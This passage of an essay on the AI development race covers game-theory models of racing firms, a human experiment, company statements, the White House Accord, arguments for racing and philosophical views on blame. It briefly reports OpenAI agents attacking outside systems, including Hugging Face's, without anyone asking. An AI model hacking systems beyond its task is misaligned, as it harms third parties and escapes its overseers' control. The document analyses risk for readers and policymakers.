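| *D* = 80 | −15 | 10 | −40 | 0 |
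| *D* = 120 | −35 | −10 | −60 | 0 |

When *D* is below 50, both companies do better if both race than if both hold back, so they aren't trapped. But people outside the companies may be much worse off, like the village downstream from the fish farms. When *D* is between 50 and 100, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both race although both would prefer that neither did. When *D* is above 100, they are in an assurance game, and each will hold back if it expects the other to.

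A company whose rival is going to race anyway gains 25 by racing too, whether *D* is 40 or 4 million. This is because holding back would give up the company's chance of winning without preventing the disaster or reducing its share of the damage.

### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a much more detailed model on this cancellation. In the model, competitors decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins them all. Because a catastrophe does the same harm to a company whether it deploys first or waits, that harm has no effect on which it chooses.

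Tan uses the term *suicide region* for conditions in which competitors deploy despite expecting a loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. The two-company example has a similar region. If the prize is *V* instead of 100, two racing companies each expect *V*/4 − *D*/2, which is negative when *V* is less than twice *D*. They therefore race at a loss for any prize below 100 when *D* is 50, and for any prize below 200 when *D* is 100.

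Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 paper Tan discusses, concluded that a worse catastrophe can make restraint stable. In their model, when the harm from an AI disaster exceeds the advantage of being first, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which each side will hold back if the other does. The same change happens in the example when *D* passes 100. Tan attributes the disagreement to timing, since Abraham and colleagues' players are deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's are already in one and assume their opponents will speed up.

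Both conclusions can be right, because the answer depends on how sure each company is that the other will race. With *D* at 120, racing leaves a company 25 better off than holding back if its rival races, but 10 worse off if its rival holds back. It should therefore hold back if it thinks there is at least a 71 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. With *D* at 200, a 33 per cent chance is enough, and with *D* at 1,000, about 5 per cent. So a worse disaster deters companies that have even a little trust in each other, but not those certain that their rival will race.

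The cancellation also requires that a second racer doesn't add to the danger. Suppose failure is 50 per cent likely with one company in the race and 60 per cent likely with two, perhaps because both cut corners. A company that joins its rival now gains 20 on average from its chance of winning but adds a tenth of *D* to its expected losses. It should stay out if *D* is above 200, even if its rival is certain to race. Many people who worry about an AI race believe that competition adds to the danger. If they are right, the size of the disaster matters more than Tan's argument suggests.

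Tan also argues that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters that stop short of total ruin, won't slow the race because the winner would still take everything. That conclusion also depends on what companies expect of each other. Suppose *D* is 80 and a warning shot convinces both companies that failure is 80 per cent likely. A company still gains 10 by racing if its rival is certain to race. But if its rival holds back, racing now leaves it 44 worse off on average, whereas before the warning it would have gained 10. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and a believable promise to hold back might be enough to end the race.

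*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. This is sensible, since people who argue about which game the companies are in often disagree mainly about such estimates.

### Why a larger field can race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they go from expecting to gain from achieving AGI to expecting to lose, but they still race.

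The two-company example shows how this can happen. When *D* is 40, two racing companies each expect to gain 5. If a third joins, each company is less likely to win and expects about −3, even if the extra company makes failure no more likely. But a company that left the race would expect −20, since it would still suffer in a disaster. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda similarly explains that firms suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

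Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving racing firms more money or computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the number of firms. When there are only a few, the extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on precautions.

They also found that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing itself to caution. This doesn't work in the two-company example when *D* is below 100, because the rival would race alone. But firms in the fuller model can choose any mixture of speed and safety, so a firm that faces less pressure can move some resources into safety without leaving the race.

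### What companies can see of each other

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in 2026 in which firms can respond to each other during the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. Developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not, so once both firms have stopped, they can keep earning profits safely.

Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 3 per cent if its rival stood still, but carries a 2 per cent chance of ending all profits for good. The firm will keep going. If the monthly risk rises to 4 per cent, it will want to stop, provided its rival stops too. If each firm can see exactly what the other is doing, the race then ends, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and have no reason to go on alone. Competition may still keep the firms going past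 the point where a firm without rivals would have stopped.

Firms find it harder to stop racing when each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. The first to stop loses ground until its rival finds out, and the risk continues in the meantime. If detection is slow enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Faster detection prevents this, but it also gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that two sensible firms will race to disaster, even in a version of the model where both would be better off stopping at once, if they suspect strongly enough that their rival is the kind that would never stop.

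In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart while safety research catches up. Safety research advances at a steady speed, *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Risk begins when the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle, and it grows with the gap between the two. The firms can race at top speed or *pace* themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research.

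The result depends on how quickly a firm's profits grow with its own capability (α), how quickly they shrink with its rival's (β), and how dangerous it is to race, as measured by the effective hazard (λ).

| Danger of racing | What can last when firms respond only to their current positions |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| λ between the two limits | Either |
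| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If it moves at nine tenths of their top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger because firms that pace themselves give up less growth.

In this model, unlike in Tan's, a great enough danger deters racing because the leading firm controls the risk. If that firm pauses, the risk can't rise until its rival catches up, so a short pause adds some safety even if the rival never slows down. In the two-company example, a company that holds back adds no safety. Which account fits AI better depends partly on how far ahead the leader is. A company with several close rivals can't delay the danger much by pausing alone.

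Companies can also hide progress by using their best AI systems internally before releasing them. If a firm doing safety research develops AI at half speed, a rival that secretly races for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before it is found out. Fudenberg and Koh found that, in the middle range of danger, pacing can last only if firms discover a rival's racing soon enough, so they might benefit from letting outsiders report on their unreleased systems.

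The earlier finding that information makes a race more dangerous concerns a different kind of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are before making a single choice, so they know when cutting safety could win the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has broken a pattern of restraint, and they can respond. News that a rival is close behind may therefore be harmful, even though news that it has slowed down helps.

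Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models include only two firms, which understand the risk correctly and care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. But firms that underestimate the risk might race in situations where the firms in the models would stop.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

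In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and a *common rule*, a limit that binds all competitors at once. The model covers a "takeoff" period that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. It includes three *frontier AI companies*, the developers of the most capable AI models of their time. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, puts a fixed 5 per cent into safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

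| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company holds back alone | 0.06% for that company, 35% for its rivals | – | 57% |
| Common rule that delays takeoff by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule with no limit on delay nearly stops capability research. AI still advances because the model assumes that each company's computing power doubles every six months. Delay reduces the danger by giving safety research more time to produce results before the most capable systems arrive.

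Gan calculates how much safer another month's delay must make the takeoff before a company will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risks of catastrophe added together. A racing company accepts the delay only if it lowers that total by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. In Gan's example, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.0025, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5, so the delay must lower the total by about 0.083. Under a common rule, it only has to lower the total by *r*, or 0.0025.

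The racing figure is about 33 times as high for two reasons. Each company counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, which turns *r* into 3*r*. Each also speeds up in the hope of winning the prize from its rivals, whereas a rule that slows all the companies equally leaves their odds unchanged.

*Unilateral restraint*, or holding back without assurance that rivals will do the same, achieves much less. If one company cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that the rule would bring. This result is consistent with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' view that one firm's caution can slow the others, but it suggests that the effect may be modest. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up if the prize is small compared with everything else the companies stand to gain.

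Spending more on safety doesn't remove the pressure to race either. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies increase their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent, but it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits from September 2026, to leave the speed of the race unchanged.

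The most surprising result is that the companies in Gan's model slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish all their capability discoveries immediately. We might expect this to make AI advance faster, but it means no company can get ahead by doing more research. Each company's discoveries also speed up all the others, so each now counts all the danger that its own work adds.

This result depends on companies publishing all their research immediately. If a company can delay its announcements or keep some research private, it again has a reason to race. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who could use the published findings without sharing their own. The model defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it omits the harm that malicious people could do with published research. The result supports the claim that private advantage drives the race more strongly than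 it supports requiring companies to publish everything.

None of these figures is a forecast. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates from data. Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ at the value that would make them do so. The 18 months are therefore an input to the model, not evidence that racing companies would move that fast. The 69 months are a result, but they depend on all these inputs.

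Some of the conclusions depend less on the model's assumptions than the numbers do. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, a common rule still reduces the risk a lot, to about 4 per cent. But the contest for the prize then explains about 44 per cent of the difference between racing and the rule, down from 65, averaged over two ways of calculating it. If the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of competition leads the companies to settle on the assumed 50 per cent. The model also leaves out customers and counts a catastrophe only as a loss to the companies, so even its common rule isn't necessarily best for society.

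### When people play the race

Real people may not behave like the companies in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play companies developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online, 44 per cent of them from South Africa.

In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them forward one and a half and earned more points straight away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

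Players who won or tied could then lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of their moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a player who chose unsafe moves half the time under a 60 per cent maximum faced a 30 per cent risk.

Both players had good reason to want a safe race when the maximum was high. In a nine-round game with a 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe would average fewer than 7. With a 10 per cent maximum, two players who always chose unsafe would average about 61 points, slightly more than two who always chose safe.

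Before collecting data, the researchers expected that players would choose safe more often with a 90 per cent maximum than with a 60 per cent one, and that players' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players often chose unsafe even when the maximum was 90 per cent. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and it seems to have made somewhat more unsafe choices than the other two, although one caption in the paper has this the other way round.

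In a further analysis, Fernández Domingos and Han found that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. We would expect this if players were copying a rival who was speeding up or defending themselves against one. But in the type of analysis the researchers had specified in advance, the link was weaker and just missed statistical significance.

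The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose unsafe, which is hard to interpret because players also get ahead by choosing unsafe. The result for players who were behind resembles the earlier finding that people who lost a guessing game became less honest, but both are tentative because they came from searching the data afterwards.

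The experiment also differs from the AI race because its risk was private. A reckless player could lose their own earnings but couldn't destroy their rival's. The experiment therefore lacked the shared disaster that drives the formal models and makes *D* drop out of the comparison in the two-company example. People might be more careful if they could ruin someone else, or less careful if they expected a rival to ruin them anyway.

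Every participant also had a rival, and only the maximum risk varied. The experiment had no group that developed the technology alone, so it can't show whether competition made people act less safely. The players' responses to their rivals' moves suggest that it might have, but people without a rival could also have chosen the unsafe moves, which paid more in every round.

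## Are AI companies trapped in a race or choosing it?

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control. They added that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

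Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists some of the people who signed the statement, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Both companies endorsed it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now "kind of" wished they were harder. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone.

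When employees of rival companies describe the same pressure, incentives are a more likely cause than one bad leader. But it is easy to sign a statement that asks for preparation. By the first evening, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's, according to a count that took staff numbers from LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the wording far too mild. He wrote that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed immediately. His comparison also raises the question of why people with such worries keep building AI.

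### What the companies say about one another

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) blamed part of the danger on a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". He had changed his mind about slowing down for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to.

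Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted only the first step on its own. A trapped company might do the same, since letting in evaluators would hurt it much less than falling behind. Leaders of rival companies also spoke in favour of slowing down. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued four companies over what they called an illegal agreement.

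OpenAI's safety policy allows its requirements to depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 the company updated its Preparedness Framework, which covers the most dangerous capabilities, to say that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks.

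The clause is a form of the replacement excuse, written in advance. Its conditions make it less alarming than it first sounds, because OpenAI can't use it to become the most careless company. But it could let OpenAI lower its standards almost to those of the most careless company, as suppliers do in Dewatripont and Tirole's race to the ethical bottom. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

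Outside experts take the pressure seriously too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts each rated the risks they knew about from a list of 24. "Competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush out unsafe AI to get ahead, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5.

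The experts estimated that competitive dynamics had a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion of damage. With practical, cost-effective precautions, they put the chance at about 7 per cent. These are averages of opinions, and different experts may have imagined different precautions. Still, the estimate fell by as many percentage points as the one for dangerous capabilities, which started higher, at 21.5 per cent. The experts apparently thought racing was one of the easier dangers to reduce.

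They also judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable to most of the 24 risks, and developers to be only moderately vulnerable. If they are right, much of the damage from a race would fall on people other than the developers, so the developers would have too little reason to stop even if they could all agree to.

### Six weeks, or three days

Companies have sometimes held back without any such agreement. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. In June, by contrast, the American government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access, according to the Center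 for American Progress, a think tank.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company continued smaller-scale research.

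The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks.

Even a long delay by one company can postpone the danger only briefly. Suppose one company would build the first dangerous system on 1 March, and its closest rival would build one on 8 March. If the leader waits six weeks and the rival doesn't, the danger arrives one week later, and the former leader is now five weeks behind. If both wait six weeks, the danger arrives six weeks later and the leader keeps its place. A company that was already behind would not postpone the danger by waiting alone.

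So a company can be free to hold back and still be trapped. A fish farmer with savings can keep her filter running, but the lake stays dirty unless her neighbours do the same. Anthropic's delay is good evidence that some restraint is possible under competition. But restraint by one company may still achieve little, and the forecasters' estimate supports that view.

Amodei (2026) thinks one company can do more than this by influencing the others, a process that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a "Race to the Top". Many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice, and he compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. He is describing his own company's success, but the mechanism is plausible because companies compete for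 staff as well as customers.

Setting an example can only spread practices that recruits care about and rivals can realistically adopt. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes, the improvement in practices doesn't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

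Amodei also says that a full pause would be both impossible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. By his account, then, competition affects how fast Anthropic builds AI more than whether it builds it.

### What the White House Accord requires

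In September 2026 the companies had a chance to accept a limit together. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

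- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI or how much computing power it may use. The accord created no new legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

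Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. Rivals can easily agree to do what most of them already do. The accord might still help with later agreements, because companies need a way to learn whether a rival is keeping its word, as Fudenberg and Koh showed with their models. But the auditors will report to each company's own board, which has little reason to pass bad news to competitors.

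The signatories did not slow down that day. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI more capable and independent, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. They disagree partly about whether the speed of development is a problem.

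### The case for racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that people who think the United States should race usually make four assumptions. The first is that AGI is possible soon. The second is that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, including militarily. The third is that it matters enormously who that is, because an authoritarian state could make its rule permanent. The fourth is that some other country is already racing or soon will be.

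If all four are true, a country that holds back may let the competitor it trusts least shape the future. Supporters can also argue that faster progress brings cures and prosperity sooner, and that safety researchers need capable systems to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He writes that trying to solve the alignment problems of those early models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

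The Trump administration has largely adopted this case. Its AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), described victory for the United States and its allies as "imperative". In February 2026 the American delegation to a summit in India rejected global governance of AI, as the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) records. In May Trump cancelled the signing of an AI order because he disliked the text. He said America was leading China and he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune (2026). He later signed a version that relied on voluntary cooperation.

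The argument about China gives American companies a reason to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but it doesn't explain why they must race one another. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead of China. A rule that slowed all of them by three months would leave them six months ahead, with the same ranking among themselves. Amodei similarly says the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He also wants tighter controls on exports to China, to protect that lead. The argument for racing is much stronger if the lead is only a few weeks, or if American companies can't stop Chinese spies from stealing their models.

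### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that announces a race gives its rivals a reason to fear defeat and to doubt that mutual restraint is possible. If the rivals respond by racing, the announcement will seem to have been accurate.

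In 2025 they didn't think countries were racing to AGI yet. Governments had invested fairly little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models for anyone to download. They cite later work by ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), who found that neither China's public statements nor the evidence about its investments showed that it was pursuing such a race. This evidence is about governments and is more than a year old, so it doesn't contradict what the companies' employees said in July 2026 about competition between companies. But it weakens the claim that China's behaviour left the United States no choice.

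AI companies can also use talk of a race to win arguments about other issues, even if they believe the race is real. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI used competition with China to argue against some regulations, including rules about copyrighted material.

They also argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, where only the order of the numbers matters, and then change two of them.

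| What the two sides do | Payoff to one side, as supporters of racing see it | Payoff after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

The payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely, including AI escaping human control and an attack by a country that fears losing. Racing would also weaken the safety research meant to prevent such disasters. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

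The payoff to a side that races alone falls from 4 to 3 because winning may not let it dominate its rivals. Rivals could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They may also be only slightly behind, and a small lead may not decide a war. And if AI improved so quickly that the leader lost control of it, the leader would have no advantage to use.

With the supporters' numbers, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With the new numbers, a side gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). A side with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race, so the table alone doesn't show that racing is against anyone's interest.

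The rest of the argument depends on whether each side can influence the other. If the numbers are treated as exact and racing is certain to make the rival race too, racing is worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 if the rival responds by holding back and 0 if it doesn't, so holding back is better whenever the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because threats, agreements and ways of checking compliance can change what a rival does.

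### Who would profit from a slowdown?

Some critics doubt that the companies' leaders mean what they say. Mowshowitz noticed that people dismissed the July statement as an attempt to protect profits. Their suspicion is understandable, because a chief executive who calls for everyone to slow down can look responsible while his company goes on selling its product and raising money to build a better one. In its leaked prospectus for a public share sale, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

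A pause could also protect the companies that are already ahead. If audits and resident evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a newcomer with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. A limit on the speed of development could also stop the newcomer from catching up. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Customers might then face higher prices and fewer choices, as drivers would if the two petrol stations agreed not to compete.

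But a company that profits from a common rule isn't necessarily lying about the trap, since the fish farmers would profit from one too. The particular rules a company supports are more revealing. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit speed. He also wanted to let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and opposed weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agreed with him on both points. A company that only wanted protection would have good reason to ask for the opposite, since one weak national law would be cheaper to follow and a shield against lawsuits could be worth billions.

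### Telling a trapped company from a willing one

As with Meta's limits on teenagers' use, the most useful evidence is whether a company supports a rule that would bind its rivals too. Amodei's proposals count in Anthropic's favour, but Congress hasn't passed them, so the company hasn't yet had to give anything up. OpenAI was vaguer when it endorsed the July statement. It said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which a company could say for years without slowing down.

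Companies that want their rivals to trust them also have a reason to let outsiders see their work. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but this will do little to build trust unless the evaluators can publish bad news without the company's permission, so that rivals can see whether it is really holding back. Anthropic also plans to produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The policy would be much easier to test than a general promise if it named the conditions under which the company would stop and the rivals whose restraint it would match.

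Internal records could show what managers feared when they rejected a precaution. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the executives wrote that a rival was about to release a similar model, that would support the idea that they were trapped in a race. If the precaution would have taken a few days and no rival was close, competition would be a poor excuse. OpenAI has also shown it can delay some things. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions".

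The American government has more freedom than any of the companies, because it can bind all the American ones at once. Its use of export controls in June showed that it could take advanced models off the market. Yet in August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for such models and chose not to publish it, so companies can't use it to check on one another. The government's main reason for avoiding stricter rules is China. One test of that reason is whether the government tries to find out if China would accept limits too. In September the two countries agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help each side learn about the other's accidents but doesn't limit what either may build.

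## If nobody intended the harm, is anybody to blame?

An AI company that says its rivals forced it to hurry is offering an excuse as well as an explanation. Bankers made a similar excuse for the mortgages they sold, and teachers for the test answers they changed. The explanation can be correct without excusing anyone, because a person who responded to a reward may still have been free to turn it down. Whether they are to blame depends on what they could have foreseen, what else they could have done, and what they would have lost by doing it.

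### Is "evil" the right word?

The philosopher Claudia Card defined evils mainly by the harm they do, not by the wickedness of the people who do it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Atrocity Paradigm*, her definition requires that the harm be reasonably foreseeable and that people culpably inflicted it, or at least "tolerated, aggravated, or maintained" it. The harm must also be intolerable, which for Card meant that it begins to make life impossible, for example by depriving people of uncontaminated food. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2001) quotes her as saying that the wrongdoing can be "negligent, reckless, unscrupulous or callous from indifference".

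Nobody has to intend an evil of this kind. A company that never checks whether its waste reaches a village's drinking water could be responsible for one. But many harms of competition are too mild to qualify, since an inflated grade or a late evening at the office doesn't make anyone's life impossible. Climate change is a more serious candidate. Card included global warming among her examples of atrocities, and Beit-Arie (2024) argues in *Is Anthropogenic Climate Change Evil?* that it meets her definition, although hardly anyone burns fuel to hurt people.

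Card's definition requires that somebody has done wrong. She later replaced "culpable" with "inexcusable", according to a review of *Confronting Evils* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If everyone who contributed to a terrible harm had a good excuse, the harm would be a disaster but not an evil in her sense.

Hannah Arendt's better-known phrase "the banality of evil" describes something else. Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. He struck her as a shallow man who had never thought seriously about what he was doing. Luban explains that readers often misunderstand the phrase because "banality" seems to describe the evil, when Arendt was describing Eichmann. Brain Pickings' *The Banality of Evil* (2017) reprints a later passage in which she wrote that evil has no depth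 and "spreads like a fungus on the surface".

Arendt didn't mean "the banality of evil" as an excuse, as Simon points out in *The banality of ideology*. She also wasn't describing unintended harm, because Eichmann knew where the trains were going. She may have been wrong about him, too. New research by the philosopher Bettina Stangneth was followed by a long dispute over whether the phrase fits his real motives, which includes *Arendt, Banality, and Benhabib* in the Jewish Review of Books. Arendt's idea is still useful for the narrower purpose of describing how an ambitious person can do great harm without hating anyone, much like the managers in Jackall's *Moral Mazes* who thought mainly about what their bosses wanted.

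The philosopher Peter Ludlow drew on Arendt and Jackall to defend people who had leaked secrets, including Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, in a September 2013 New York Times essay, "The Banality of Systemic Evil", which The Society Pages summarises. By "systemic evil" he meant serious wrong that an organisation does while its members follow its rules. *On whistleblowers and recognizing goodness* (Lilly, 2013) reports that he thought we can't expect a system to behave morally unless people make it do so.

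Ludlow's term comes closest to describing harm that nobody intended, because it puts the fault in the rules and rewards. It fits competition less well, since rival companies don't share a set of orders. Ludlow didn't think blaming the system excused its members. He admired the leakers because they had acted on their own judgement, which makes sense only if people inside a bad system remain responsible for what they do.

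### "My part made no difference"

A hundred armed bandits enter a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they return, but some of them now feel guilty. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice losing one, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go as hungry as before, yet no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

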